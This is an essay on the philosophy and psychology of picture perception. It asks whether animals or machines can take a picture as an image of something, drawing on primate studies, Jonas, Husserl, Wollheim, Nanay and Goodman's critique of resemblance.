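# Whether an artificial system can represent something as an image of another thing

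## Responding to a likeness and taking it as an image

An image, such as a photograph, painting or drawing, shows another thing by looking like it in some respects. People, many animals and many computer systems respond to images, but not every way of responding involves treating the image as an image. Psychologists need this distinction whenever they show a monkey photographs in place of real objects. It applies equally to a machine that takes in its surroundings through a camera.

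Suppose an animal that knows real bananas sees a life-size photograph of a banana slice. It might sort the photograph by colour and shape, grouping it with other pale yellow discs without connecting it to bananas. It might try to eat the photograph. Or it might treat the photograph as a picture of food, for instance by choosing it in a task that requires picking something edible, but not trying to eat it.

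The primate researchers Fagot, Martin-Malivel and Dépy named these responses independence, confusion and equivalence in 2000. Leighty, Menzel and Fragaszy (2008) explain the terms in *How young children and chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) perceive objects*. In independence, the viewer processes the picture without regard to what it depicts. In confusion, the viewer does not tell picture and object apart, and so processes both in the same way. In equivalence, the viewer connects the two, recognizes that they are physically distinct, and understands that the flat picture depicts the solid object. The name "equivalence" is a little unfortunate, because it sounds like treating picture and object as the same, which is confusion. Fagot and Parron (2010), in *Picture Perception in Birds*, regard the three as distinct cognitive levels.

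Parron (2018), in *Pictorial Competence in Primates*, describes a case of independence in capuchin monkeys. The monkeys learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, but they were going by colour, because the photographs of people happened to contain more red. They had seemed to recognise people. Richard Lynch Garner, who studied monkeys in the 1890s, reported a much older case of confusion, which Persson (2008) quotes in *Pictorial Primates*. Garner gave one of his monkeys a cup with bright flowers on the side. She would often stop drinking her milk to play with the flowers, and never seemed to understand why she could not get hold of them. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that animals respond to likenesses only in these two ways.

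The same viewer can respond to a likeness in different ways at different times. Langbein, Eggert and Siebert (2025), in *Training and transfer test to study the referential understanding of conspecific photographs*, say that an animal that has never seen a picture starts in confusion. With repeated exposure, it may then take what Fagot called the low road, to independence, or the high road, to equivalence. Bovet and Vauclair (2000), in *Picture recognition in animals and humans*, a review of earlier experiments, cite sheep that lost interest in a picture of another sheep once they found it was not real, and offer this as a way to tell recognition from confusion. The loss of interest does suggest that the confusion had ended, but it does not establish recognition, because a sheep on the low road would also lose interest in what it saw as only a patterned sheet.

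Bovet and Vauclair review reports of adults without experience of pictures who could not make out what a photograph showed until someone pointed out the details. Members of a remote Ethiopian population came to recognise drawings only gradually, and seemed to find the task stressful. Bovet and Vauclair judge true equivalence to be a limited case that researchers rarely observe in animals or even in humans.

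### Pictures, subjects and being about something

The vehicle of an image is the physical thing that carries it, such as the photograph's paper and ink, or a screen. The subject is what the image shows, here the slice of banana. A representation is a state or object that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The photograph is a representation, and on the usual view of minds, a monkey's expectation that there is banana under a cup is one too. The content of a representation is how it presents the thing it stands for. The photograph's content is roughly that the slice is round and pale yellow, with small dark seeds near the middle.

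Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which is different from having intentions. A belief that it rained yesterday is about yesterday's rain, whether or not the believer intends anything.

A representation misrepresents an object when it is about that object but wrong about it. If a faulty printer turns the banana slice blue, the result is a bad photograph of that slice rather than an accurate photograph of some other slice that is blue.

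Taking something as an image requires more than sensitivity to similarity, which is responding to one thing according to how much it resembles another. Bovet and Vauclair note that a male robin will react to a tuft of red feathers as if it were another robin, even when the tuft does not look like a bird. The resemblance that matters to the robin is a single patch of red. We can explain his reaction without supposing that he takes the tuft to represent a robin.

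Discussions of pictures and minds often conflate two questions. One is whether a system has states that are about something, rather than states that only vary with it, as the number of rings in a tree varies with its age. The other is whether the system can take one thing as an image of another. A dog that runs to its bowl when it hears a tin rattle plausibly has a state about food, and that state can be wrong, since the tin may contain screws. That would not show that the dog could recognize a photograph of the bowl as an image of it.

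Taking the photograph as a picture of a banana slice means being in a state about both the photograph and the slice, so a system without states about anything cannot do it. A sceptic who thinks that no machine has such states therefore has no reason to change their mind when a machine handles pictures well, and will look for some other explanation of the skill.

Taking something as an image also requires three things. The system needs a content for the picture, which means registering the photograph as a photograph, or at least as an inedible flat sheet. It needs a content for the subject, the slice of banana. And it needs a relation that runs from the picture to the subject. The developmental psychologist Judy DeLoache and her colleagues have a similar list, the "three Rs" of representation, referent and relation. Bovet and Vauclair use it to make the point that a viewer who sees only a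 piece of paper, or only the object, does not yet understand pictures. However, the word "relation" doesn't specify the direction, which matters a good deal.

Independence meets only the requirement that the animal represent the picture. In confusion, the animal represents the subject but applies that representation to the wrong thing. When it bites a photograph of a banana, it represents the paper as banana. The animal misrepresents the paper, though the photograph may be accurate.

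### Four tests

How a viewer interprets a picture has to be inferred from the viewer's behavior or internal processes. The four tests below are meant to help with that. They are drawn from several parts of the literature, and no single author proposes them as a set.

A system passes the telling-apart test if it treats a picture and the thing it shows differently, in ways that suit each, even when only one of them is present. Without this last condition the test would be too weak, because some of the baboons in *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons* (Parron, Call and Fagot, 2008) ate a picture of banana although they could tell it from a real slice when they saw both.

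A test for transfer checks whether what a system learns about a thing affects how it responds to a picture of it, or the reverse. Bovet and Vauclair call this effect "transfer of influence", a term from earlier work on pigeons' memory for places, and treat it as the sign that an animal has established some correspondence between objects and their photographs. Many experiments test for little besides transfer, and it is easy to find. In *Visual Perception of Photographs of Rotated 3D Objects in Goldfish (Carassius auratus)*, Wegman, Morrison and colleagues (2022) showed photographs of a plastic turtle and a plastic frog to six goldfish that had already learned to choose between the models themselves. The fish chose correctly 88.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% with the models in the earlier study. But the turtle was green and grey and the frog yellow and red, and Wegman and colleagues acknowledge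 that the fish may have relied on colour. A fish would also have done well if it mistook the photograph for the model, or if it understood that the photograph was a picture of the model. Wegman and colleagues therefore leave open whether goldfish can see photographs as representations of real objects.

Leighty and colleagues try to make the notion of equivalence more precise by dividing it into two submodes. In the featural submode, a viewer matches some local detail, such as a red stripe, between picture and object. In the complex submode, the viewer learns the object's overall form and the arrangement of its parts from the picture. They point out that viewers could use featural matching to solve many of the search tasks that researchers use to show an understanding of pictures. This warning is useful, but complex equivalence still only describes how much information a viewer transfers from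 picture to object. A viewer could transfer the whole arrangement of parts without any idea that one depicts the other.

A system should also be able to tell images from objects and transfer learning between them at the same time. Bovet and Vauclair describe pigeons that could learn to separate food from non-food, or real objects from pictures, but could not do both at once. Either result alone might suggest that the pigeons had made good progress toward understanding pictures.

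The test of direction is whether the system treats the picture as being of the thing, and not the reverse. However closely the photograph and the slice match, only the photograph is an image of the other. Parron's definition includes this direction, since she describes a picture interpreted in the equivalence mode as "an object which represents another object".

The remaining test is whether the system allows that the picture may be wrong. If the photograph is blue and the slice is yellow, the system should treat the photograph as inaccurate, but still as a photograph of that slice. This test is needed in addition to direction because most one-way relations have nothing to do with picturing. For example, a daughter may inherit her looks from her mother, and not the reverse, but having a different nose doesn't make her an inaccurate picture of her mother.

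The table compares the three responses on the tests. It also includes a fourth, called "twins," in which the viewer treats the picture and the thing as two similar objects.

| Response | Telling apart | Transfer | Direction | Picture may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Passes, but only because nothing connects the two | Fails, unless a shared colour or shape is enough | Fails | Fails |
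| Confusion | Fails | Passes, but only because the viewer takes the picture for the thing | Fails | Fails |
| Twins | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Equivalence, in the full sense | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The entries for equivalence depend on the words "in the full sense". Definitions that include a symbolic relation, or one object representing another, imply direction. They also imply the possibility of error if a representation can be wrong. The experimental criteria for equivalence often require less than these definitions do.

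### Picture and thing as twins

A person can tell two similar things apart, and use each to learn about the other, without taking either as an image of the other. A host who knows that two sisters are identical twins will not give one a second dinner because the other is hungry. If either twin turns out to be allergic to nuts, the host would sensibly ask before serving nuts to the other. But the twins' likeness is mutual and neither is a picture of the other, so a scar on one sister's chin does not make her a mistaken version of her twin.

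The host can be mistaken. If the sister eats nuts every day, the host's expectation was false, but the twin who prompted it was not a false representation of anybody. So a system does not pass the test about error just by being surprised when the picture and the thing fail to match. Its surprise shows that it had an expectation about the thing, but not that it holds the picture to be wrong.

An animal or a machine could treat the photograph and the banana slice in this way, as two objects that look alike, only one of which is edible. It would not try to eat the paper, and it would use each object as a guide to the other. It would also meet Bovet and Vauclair's well-known criterion for equivalence, which is that a discrimination transfers both from objects to pictures and from pictures to objects. Their review describes a budgerigar that learned to discriminate between other budgerigars on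 colour slides and carried this over to live birds; transfer from live birds to slides also occurred. But two-way transfer is symmetrical, and a viewer who regarded the slide and the bird only as two things that look alike would show it too. Bovet and Vauclair do not discuss this possibility. Their stricter criterion, that the subject should still make the match when the picture is a drawing or an outline, does not exclude it either, because a viewer can also recognise a lookalike from its outline.

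To exclude the twins response, an experiment would need a picture that resembles two things equally but depicts only one of them. Suppose two slices of banana look identical from above. Someone lifts one in full view of the viewer, photographs its underside, and puts it back. The photograph shows a patch of rot. A viewer who takes the photograph as a picture of that slice has a reason to avoid that slice in particular, whereas a viewer who goes by resemblance has the same reason to avoid both, since the photograph looks no more like one than the other. Suppose the viewer then discovers that the patch was dirt on the lens. If it goes back to the slice and from then on treats the photograph as a faulty picture of that same slice, it has gone some way towards passing the tests for both direction and error. A learned rule about slices and cameras could still produce this behaviour, so the experiment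 would rule out the twins response more firmly than it would establish an understanding of pictures.

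## Philosophical accounts of seeing something as an image

Hans Jonas thought animals were capable only of independence and confusion because they perceive "either sameness or otherness, but not both in one" (quoted in Fossa, 2015, *Vision, Image and Symbol*). In confusion, an animal perceives only the sameness between a picture and its object, and in independence only the otherness. People easily perceive both, seeing that a photograph of a banana is like a banana and also that it is merely like one.

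Philosophers have explained this "both in one" differently. Some describe it as an experience, others as something a visual system does, and Jonas himself tied the ability to being alive. The choice of account matters a good deal for machines, because a machine might do what a visual system does, but it is much more doubtful whether one could have the experience, and no present machine is alive.

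### Jonas on form and thing

Jonas published his essay on image-making in German in 1961 and made it a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. He wanted a sign by which we could recognise a human being, whatever its body looked like, and chose the picture. Anyone who finds a drawing of a bull on a cave wall knows that a person has been there. Jonas then asked what an image is and what a creature must be able to do to deal with one.

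*Hans Jonas' Image Theory* (Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo, 2024) finds seven properties of images in Jonas's account: likeness, intentionality, incompleteness, selection, alteration, visibility and neutralisation. A charcoal drawing of a bull on a rock wall is like a bull, and somebody made it to be like one, so a chance resemblance in the rock would not qualify. (Jonas uses "intentionality" here to mean the maker's intention persisting in the product, which is narrower than being about something.) The likeness is incomplete, since a complete one would be a second bull. The artist therefore has to select features, perhaps keeping the horns and the line of the back. She may also alter what she keeps, to make the bull easier to recognise, to please the eye, or because she draws badly. The drawing presents the bull's visible form. Neutralisation means that the image does not take part in the causal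 interactions that real things have with each other, so the drawn bull never charges or grows old, even though the charcoal may flake off the wall.

Two of these properties help answer whether a picture can be wrong. If every image is incomplete, a picture that leaves out a bull's far side is not mistaken. Alteration through lack of skill can be a mistake, and a viewer who understands this can see a picture of a bull with five legs and attribute the extra leg to the artist's error.

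Jonas also distinguished three layers: the material support (here the wall with its charcoal), the depicted object (the bull), and between them the image itself, "a third, ideal entity". The image is distinct from the wall, because someone could copy the same image onto paper, and from the bull, which may be long dead. It is close to what we have called content. Fossa points out that the viewer must distinguish the image from both the wall and the bull. A viewer who cannot tell the image from the bull is under an illusion.

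According to Jonas, the power to separate a thing's form from the thing itself makes this possible. Sight already does this in part. A monkey that walks around a banana sees it from changing angles and still recognises it as one banana, and Jonas was willing to credit the higher animals with this kind of abstraction. But in the monkey it happens automatically and serves only to recognise what is there. On Jonas's view, an animal's memories also come back only when a need or a perception prompts them. A person can call up the look of a banana when none is present, change it in imagination, and use it to guide a drawing. Jonas called this "eidetic freedom", from the Greek *eidos* ("form").

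A machine might perform all the functions described so far: storing the look of a thing separately from the thing, retrieving it at will, modifying it, and using it to steer movement. But Jonas saw eidetic freedom as a late stage of a development that begins with metabolism. An organism keeps its form while matter passes through it, and it has to act to go on existing. This gives it a self, a world, and a gap between them to bridge. Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo describe making tools and images as ways of increasing the distance between the human being and the immediate demands of life. A machine has no such demands to distance itself from. Jonas had written a critique of cybernetics in 1953, and it seems very unlikely that he would have made an exception for neural networks.

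Yet Jonas's analysis of images does not depend on metabolism. None of the seven properties involves it, and neither does the requirement to keep support, image and object apart. A reader could therefore accept the analysis and still reject the requirement that the subject be alive. To defend that requirement, Jonas would need to show that only a being with something at stake can have a world of objects. This may be true, but it concerns whether a machine's states are about anything, rather than images in particular.

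Jonas held that sight gives us an object whole and at a distance, for calm contemplation. In a review of *The Phenomenon of Life*, Di Paolo calls him "rather absolutist" on this point and objects that looking at even a still object requires constant movement, because the eyes have to scan, focus and follow contours. If Di Paolo is right, a system that receives a single still frame lacks the eye movement that a person has even when standing motionless before a painting.

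### Husserl's image consciousness

Half a century before Jonas, Edmund Husserl also distinguished three things involved in seeing an image. Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of experience as it is for the person who has it. In his lectures of 1904–05, he considered a photograph of a child. The first thing is the physical photograph, a piece of paper that can tear or hang crooked. The second is the child, who is somewhere else. The third is the small greyish figure that appears to anyone who looks at the photograph, which Husserl called the "image object". This figure can't be the paper, which is flat and rectangular, or the child, who is neither grey nor a few centimetres tall. He concluded that the image object only appears and does not exist anywhere, either in the world or in the mind.

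According to Husserl, viewers do not mistake the figure in a picture of a child for a real child because the figure conflicts with its surroundings. It seems to stand in a space of its own, which does not fit with the paper, frame and wall that viewers also see. The figure also conflicts with the child it depicts. The figure is grey and the child has pink cheeks, so viewers are aware of the child through something that visibly differs from her.

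Waxworks show what happens when the conflict with the surroundings is missing. Husserl described meeting a charming lady on the stairs of a wax museum, then realizing she was a wax figure. Until he noticed, there was no image for him, because he mistakenly perceived a real woman. Afterwards, he saw the same shape as a figure of a woman.

The conflict between figure and child is useful because it makes the possibility of a poor picture part of seeing something as a picture. A viewer who sees a grey figure and thinks of a rosy child already attributes the greyness to the photograph, not the child. Jonas's phrase about sameness and otherness doesn't specify whether a difference between an image and its object should be attributed to the image or the object.

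Husserl stated this in terms of experience. If nothing appears to a system, it has no image object, and so nothing that could conflict with the wall or the child. An engineer could try to restate the structure without reference to experience, as a system that keeps separate records for the sheet, the figure and the child and registers the mismatches between them. Husserl would not have called this image consciousness, but most tests of picture understanding require less.

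### Wollheim and twofoldness

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim developed his account in opposition to that of the art historian Ernst Gombrich. *Triangulating Depiction* (Marchetti, 2025) describes their disagreement. Gombrich compared looking at a picture to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never as both at once. He thought the viewer switches between seeing a marked surface and having an illusion of the scene. This amounts to alternating between independence and a mild form of confusion in which the viewer knows better. Wollheim replied that we are aware of the surface and the scene at the same time. He called this experience "seeing-in", because we see the scene in the surface, and its double character "twofoldness".

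In *Seeing-In as Aspect Perception*, Dorsch (2016) lists five features of the experience of seeing-in. The viewer is visually aware of the flat surface and its marks, is visually aware of what the picture shows, and is never aware of only one of these. The two awarenesses are aspects of a single experience, and neither could occur on its own in quite the same form. The viewer also has some awareness of depth. Wollheim thought that even abstract paintings produce this awareness of depth. In Malevich's *Black Circle*, we see the black as in front of the white, behind it, or level with it, although the canvas itself contains no such arrangement.

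Seeing-in also occurs without pictures, as when people see faces in clouds or landscapes in stained walls. Wollheim holds that clouds still depict nothing, because nobody made them so that we would see faces in them. A picture has a "standard of correctness", a right answer about what we should see in it, which the maker's intention helps to fix. Suppose a painter paints one of two identical twins, and a visitor who knows only the other twin sees her in the canvas. His experience could be the same as that of a visitor who sees the right twin, but he is wrong because the painter set out to paint her sister.

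Twofoldness therefore meets some of our requirements. It has a direction, since a viewer sees the sister in the canvas but not the canvas in the sister. It also requires the viewer to distinguish the picture from its subject and connect them in the same act. But it doesn't allow for error, which depends on facts about the picture's origin. Even a machine that somehow had the full twofold experience would still need to understand that pictures have origins.

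A trompe-l'oeil is a painting that tricks the viewer into seeing real objects, such as a violin that seems to hang on a door. According to Dorsch, the deceived viewer is aware of what the painting depicts but not that it is a depiction. Her perceptual experience is ordinary but mistaken, and she can usually correct it by stepping to one side. The case does not settle the dispute between Gombrich and Wollheim, since Gombrich could say that the alternation he describes has stopped at the depicted object. But both must agree that a viewer who is unaware of the painted surface does not see the painting as a picture. She recognizes the violin perfectly well without taking the painting as an image. The ability to name what a picture shows is therefore a poor measure of whether a viewer, or a machine, takes it as a picture.

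Seeing something in a picture also does not require being able to name it. *Seeing-as, seeing-in, seeing-with*, an essay on looking through images, points out that we often see that something is in front of us without being able to tell what it is. Dorsch likewise holds that a viewer must at least recognise in a picture some object or figure distinct from the surface. A child who looks at a drawing of an armadillo and asks what it is meets this requirement.

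Jasper Johns's paintings of targets raise the opposite problem from trompe-l'oeil. A target is flat, and the painting looks exactly like one. Dorsch argues that we can probably never recognise such a painting as a picture by looking at it. A visitor can still read the label, but Dorsch responds that knowing something is a depiction is different from experiencing it as one. This seems right about experience, but the visitor who has read the label does take the canvas as an image of a target. She won't throw darts at it, and if a ring is missing she may wonder whether Johns left it out on purpose. So it seems one can take something as an image through knowledge, without the experience Wollheim described, and this would be the more promising route for a machine.

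### Two visual pathways

The philosopher Bence Nanay kept Wollheim's twofoldness but removed awareness from its definition. In his 2011 version, the viewer's visual system must represent the surface and the scene simultaneously, whether consciously or not. *The Dorsal‐Ventral Account of Picture Perception* (Ferretti, 2026) reviews this approach and explains its advantages. We often fail to notice the surface when absorbed in a picture, and it is questionable whether anyone can consciously perceive certain properties of the surface and of the depicted object at the same time. Neither is a problem if the visual system can represent the surface unconsciously. Nanay's definition also makes twofoldness a condition on what the visual system does rather than on what the viewer experiences.

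Nanay took the details from a model that the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale published in 1995. Two pathways lead out of the primary visual cortex. The ventral pathway runs to the lower temporal lobe and mainly serves to recognise objects. The dorsal pathway runs to the parietal lobe and guides action, so it must track where things are relative to the body. People with damage to the ventral pathway can fail to recognise objects and pictures of objects, whereas damage to the dorsal pathway impairs visually guided actions such as reaching.

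Nanay made four claims:

- Ventral perception represents the depicted scene.
- Dorsal perception does not represent the depicted scene.
- Dorsal perception represents the surface.
- Ventral perception may or may not represent the surface.

The two dorsal claims rest on spatial differences between a picture's surface and the object it depicts. Mohan Matthen, who first applied the distinction to pictures in 2005, observed that we can describe a depicted object in detail but cannot direct our movements towards it. The photographed banana is at no particular distance from the viewer's hand. If she walks past the photograph, the paper appears to narrow, but the banana's other side never comes into view. Since the dorsal pathway tracks such distances and changes, Nanay concluded that it must represent the paper. In 2015 he made an exception for trompe-l'oeil. He proposed that the dorsal pathway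 also represents the painted violin, and that this is why the violin looks as if one could take it down.

The claim that dorsal perception ignores the scene conflicts with a large body of evidence, cited by Ferretti, that dorsal areas respond to objects in ordinary pictures. When someone sees a picture of a cup, a circuit for grasping prepares the whole-hand grip that suits a cup, not the finger-and-thumb pinch that suits a sheet of paper. If dorsal areas respond this way to ordinary pictures, that response can't be what distinguishes trompe-l'oeil. Marchetti reports similar findings from the philosopher Robert Briscoe, who uses them to argue that seeing things in pictures and seeing them face to face are the same kind of psychological state. Marchetti nevertheless presents Nanay's four claims as support for Wollheim.

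Ferretti's own solution is to separate three facts about a depicted cup: we can't pick it up, it doesn't look as if we could, and our motor system prepares to pick it up anyway. The preparation fades because ventral processing has detected a flat surface. With a trompe-l'oeil, ventral processing fails to detect the surface, so a painted violin looks solid. In his later work, Ferretti says that the ventral and dorsal pathways cooperate in nearly everything, and he attributes the detection of the surface to a "mainly ventral interplay". This later account fits the evidence better than Nanay's, but partly because it is less specific. Nanay's claim made a clear prediction that experiments could contradict, while it is harder to say what result would contradict an interplay.

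Marchetti describes a proposal by the psychologists Reinhard Niederée and Dieter Heyer that gives a reason beyond the two pathways to think the visual system must keep track of the surface. It starts from the fact that a picture gives the eyes contradictory information. Shading, perspective and overlap indicate depth, while the comparison between the two eyes and the focus of the lens indicate a flat sheet. On their model, the visual system sorts these cues into one set for the sheet and one for the scene, with some information passing between them, rather than averaging them into one shallow scene. Marchetti takes this as a basis for Wollheim's simultaneous awareness, but it is better evidence for Nanay's simultaneous representation, because the sorting could happen without the viewer being aware of both results.

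These functional accounts don't require a system to be alive or to have experiences. A robot with two cameras and an arm could use one process to work out where a poster is and another to recognise the street printed on it, and so avoid trying to drive down the street. A program that receives only a photograph as a file has fewer cues, because it can't compare views from two cameras, refocus or move to one side. If the photograph shows a poster, the program has to infer the poster's surface from an edge, a fold or a patch of glare. The file itself is not a surface that the program sees, just as we don't see our own retinas.

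But a viewer can represent both a surface and a scene without taking one as a picture of the other. Much of the research on the two pathways was done with monkeys, so the baboons that ate photographs of banana presumably had both pathways working. The functional accounts explain well how a viewer avoids reaching for a depicted cup, but not how the viewer knows that the sheet is a picture of the cup, or that the cup's odd colour may be a printing error. A viewer who thought the sheet and the cup were merely similar could also have both representations.

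### Whether only humans can do it

Jonas thought that his analysis of images had shown what separates humans from animals. According to Fossa and Franzini Tibaldeo, he started from a historical fact, the appearance of human artefacts in prehistory, and asked what their makers must have been able to do. This kind of reasoning can show that the people who painted bulls could take a painting as an image, but it can't show that creatures who paint nothing are unable to do so, since they may have the ability without using it to paint.

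Jonas closed this gap by claiming that making an image presupposes the ability to perceive something as an image, and that perceiving something as an image means being able to make one (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2021, *Bild*, a handbook entry on Jonas's concept of the image). If this is right, the absence of paintings by animals is evidence that animals do not see paintings as paintings; otherwise, it proves very little.

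The claim that perceivers must be able to make images looks too strong, since a person paralysed from birth can surely understand a family photograph. Jonas could answer that she has the underlying capacity and lacks only the use of her limbs. But his own theory distinguishes the control of imagination by form from the control of movement by form, and only drawing needs the second. He wrote that without control of movement the possession of a rational faculty "would be futile", which still allows that a creature could have one. His argument shows at most that someone who sees a drawing as a drawing can imagine it done differently, and an animal or a machine might be able to do this without ever producing a drawing.

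A result from the psychologist Julian Hochberg would be consistent with Jonas's view that children learn to take pictures as pictures only when they are able to make them. *Homo Pictor Redux* recalls that Hochberg studied a child who had never seen pictures and who, at 19 months, could interpret line drawings and then photographs. Presumably the child had not made any pictures either, but the essay points out that the result doesn't show whether the child was aware of a difference between the picture and the real object.

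Jonas also claims that making images presupposes perceiving them. Programs that generate images are a possible counterexample, though he could reply that the intention behind such images belongs to the people who build and use the programs.

Even if we grant the link between making and perceiving images, the claim that only humans have these abilities is still empirical. It depends on the premise that no animal makes images, which doesn't follow from the seven properties. Jonas supported this premise by arguing that image-making has no biological purpose. This is doubtful, since a hunter could use a drawing to teach others where to aim, and a lack of purpose would make animal pictures unlikely but not impossible. Jonas also accepted that the boundaries between human and animal abilities are fluid. An experiment in which an ape treated a photograph as a possibly inaccurate picture of a particular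 object would refute his claim about animals but not his account of images.

One could also deny human uniqueness by widening the concept of an image. Bredekamp and Thurner (2022) argue in *“Je ne sçai quoi”* for a theory that includes images produced by animals and by evolution, and that no longer centres on human artifice. On such a theory, the eyespots on a moth's wing might well count as an image. This does not contradict Jonas, whose claim was about seeing an image as an image. A bird that flees from the eyespots has taken them for eyes, so it does not see them as an image.

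In *Homo Pictor and the Linguistic Turn*, Schirra and Sachs-Hombach try to draw a conceptual claim from Jonas's idea, not just an empirical one. They note that, as far as anyone knows, only humans use pictures and only humans talk. They conclude that this is not a coincidence, because the ability to use pictures and the ability to make assertions depend on each other conceptually, so no creature could have just one of them.

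Seeing something as an image and understanding language can both involve situations that are not at hand. Someone looking at a picture of a bull on a wall has to keep the absent bull apart from the present wall, and someone who hears that there was a bull here yesterday has to do much the same. Understanding that a picture may be wrong might also require understanding claims. A drawing of a bull with five legs could be a record of a deformed animal, a joke, or a failed attempt at a normal one, so whether it is wrong depends on what it is for. If a picture can only be wrong when somebody uses it to claim something, then understanding that it may be wrong requires understanding claims. However, Wollheim's standard of correctness suggests that a picture can be wrong without being used to claim anything. A portrait can get the sitter's nose wrong because the painter was trying to capture that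 nose.

Infants are not a clear counterexample to Schirra and Sachs-Hombach's thesis. Marchetti mentions evidence that children may see things in pictures at about 8 months, some 7 months before they show an understanding of make-believe, and uses it against Kendall Walton's theory that seeing a picture involves a kind of make-believe. Infants of 8 months don't make assertions either. But Schirra and Sachs-Hombach's thesis is about using pictures, which is more than seeing things in them, and it would still hold if these infants were merely recognising objects. For a similar reason, people born blind, who have language and may never use a picture, are not a clear counterexample either. Jonas, at least, held that blind people have the general faculty of vision and lack only the sense of sight.

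Text-only language models are a more awkward case for the thesis. They produce sentences that have the form of assertions, but they have never processed a picture. If they really assert things but can't use pictures, then one ability can exist without the other. Defenders of the thesis would have to deny that these models assert anything. There may be good reasons to deny this, but the models' inability to use pictures can't be one of them, since that argument would assume the thesis it is meant to defend.

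## Why resemblance alone does not represent

A charcoal drawing of a bull looks something like a bull, and Jonas counted likeness among the properties of every image. But likeness alone does not make something a drawing of a bull. If it did, a machine that measured how alike two things are would already have most of what it needs to deal with pictures.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that resemblance alone is enough for representation at the start of *Languages of Art* (1968). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) counts the book, along with works by Gombrich and Wollheim, as a turning point in English-language philosophy of art.

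### Goodman's argument

*Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on Goodman's first chapter, gives two versions of the view he attacked. On one, A represents B if and only if A appreciably resembles B. On the other, A represents B to the extent that A resembles B.

Goodman compared the logic of resemblance and representation. Resemblance is reflexive, meaning that everything resembles itself. A slice of banana resembles itself more than anything else does, but it is not a picture of itself. (A painting can represent itself if it shows a gallery wall with that same painting on it, but resembling itself is not enough.) Resemblance is also symmetric. If a photograph of the slice resembles it, the slice resembles the photograph to the same degree, but the slice is not a picture of the photograph.

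So resemblance, even when it could not be greater, is not sufficient for representation. The version with degrees is even less plausible, since it makes the slice the best possible picture of itself.

Goodman also pointed out that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble things in the world. A photograph of a banana slice has more in common with a photograph of a fire engine than with any fruit, because both photographs are thin, rectangular and glossy. So anyone who claims that pictures resemble their subjects has to specify in what respects.

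Resemblance may still matter to pictures. Goodman thought it was unnecessary because almost anything can stand for anything else. A general can use a salt cellar to stand for a tank, for example, but the salt cellar is not an image of a tank, since it does not look like one.

A defender of resemblance might try to repair the theory by making it work in only one direction, so that a flat, marked surface represents a solid thing whenever it resembles that thing closely enough. The slice would then no longer count as a picture of the photograph, or of itself, because it is not a flat, marked surface.

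The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a counterexample to this repair. An ant crawls across a beach and leaves a line in the sand that happens to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The line is flat, Churchill was solid, and the likeness may be excellent. We may even see Churchill in the sand, much as we see faces in clouds. But the ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, and few people would say that its trail represents him. If somebody drew a sketch of Churchill on the same beach that matched the trail exactly, only the sketch would be a picture of him, so no further condition on how the marks look can separate the two.

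### Resemblance as one ingredient

If the sketch and the trail look the same, whether each one represents something must depend on other facts, such as how it came about or what people do with it. Most defenders of resemblance accept this and treat resemblance as one factor among several.

Goodman considered a compromise of this kind, which Kortbein sets out in notes on the chapter. Once a picture refers to a thing, it represents that thing to the extent that it resembles it. Goodman objected that nobody can copy an object "just as it is", because there is no single way that it is. The sitter for a portrait is a man and also a bunch of atoms. This is a good reason to think that somebody has to choose the respects in which a picture should resemble its subject. But resemblance may still matter a lot after that choice. A police sketch that gets the nose and jaw right can help a stranger pick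 out the suspect, which his name alone would not.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded the modern study of signs, called a sign an icon if it signifies by likeness, an index if it signifies by a real connection, as smoke signifies fire, and a symbol if it signifies by a habit or rule, as most words do. On his account, a likeness becomes an icon only when someone uses it as a sign of the thing it is like. The ant's trail could therefore become an icon of Churchill if a passer-by used it to show a child what Churchill looked like. A photograph of the slice is both an icon and an index, since light from the slice produced it.

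Other theorists appeal to experienced resemblance, which need not be symmetric. Someone can experience the photograph as like a banana slice without ever experiencing the slice as like a photograph. This answers the objection about symmetry but not the one about the ant's trail, because we also experience the trail as like Churchill.

Even intended resemblance is not sufficient for representation. Briscoe (2016), in *Depiction, Pictorial Experience, and Vision Science*, explains in more detail what use contributes. He calls anything designed to look like something else a solid model, including sculptures, film sets and decoys. A hunter's decoy duck has to look like a duck, and its maker intended it to, but it conveys no information about ducks. It serves as a substitute for a duck, whereas an architect's model represents a house.

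Briscoe proposes two necessary conditions for a model to represent its original by likeness:

- Guidance: the model has the job of guiding what its viewers do with the original, or what they believe about how it looks, and they can succeed (except by accident) only if the model really resembles the original in the intended respects.
- Systematicity: what viewers do depends on the model's visible features in a regular way, so that if the model had looked different, they would have succeeded only if the original had differed correspondingly.

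Suppose a painter consults an architect's model to decide how much red paint to buy for the doors of a house. If the model had shown green doors, he would have bought green paint, and he would have been right only if the doors of the house were to be green. The relation has a direction because the model's function is to guide how people deal with the house, while the house has no such function for the model. Neither of two twins has the function of guiding how a host deals with the other, even if the host learns something about one from the other.

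Briscoe extends this to pictures. He argues that a painting gives its viewer an experience of a three-dimensional scene, and that this apparent scene acts as a virtual model of the subject. This is a reply to Goodman's remark that paintings mostly resemble other paintings. The canvas does mostly resemble other paintings, but on Briscoe's theory the resemblance that matters is between the apparent scene and the subject.

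He also argues that a decoy can be the wrong colour without misrepresenting mallards. Its colour is wrong if its maker meant it to match a mallard and it doesn't, but the decoy was never meant to inform anyone about mallards. This refines our test about error, because a system could reject a bad copy without understanding that a picture can be wrong about its subject.

Another candidate for what resemblance lacks is a causal link, which was Putnam's own answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states his causal constraint for words: a term refers to an object only if there is "an appropriate causal connection" between them. The constraint works well for photographs. If two slices of banana look identical, the photograph is of the one that reflected light into the lens. But the constraint gives only a necessary condition, and a bear's paw print is causally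 connected to the bear without being a picture of it. Briscoe uses the print as an example of natural information, which one thing carries about another when a real connection between them lets us learn about one from the other. The constraint also fits some pictures badly, such as paintings of dragons, since no dragon caused them.

These accounts differ on which ingredient matters most, and different kinds of picture may need different ones. But on all of them, comparing two things isn't enough to tell whether one is a picture of the other.

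### Similarity as a number

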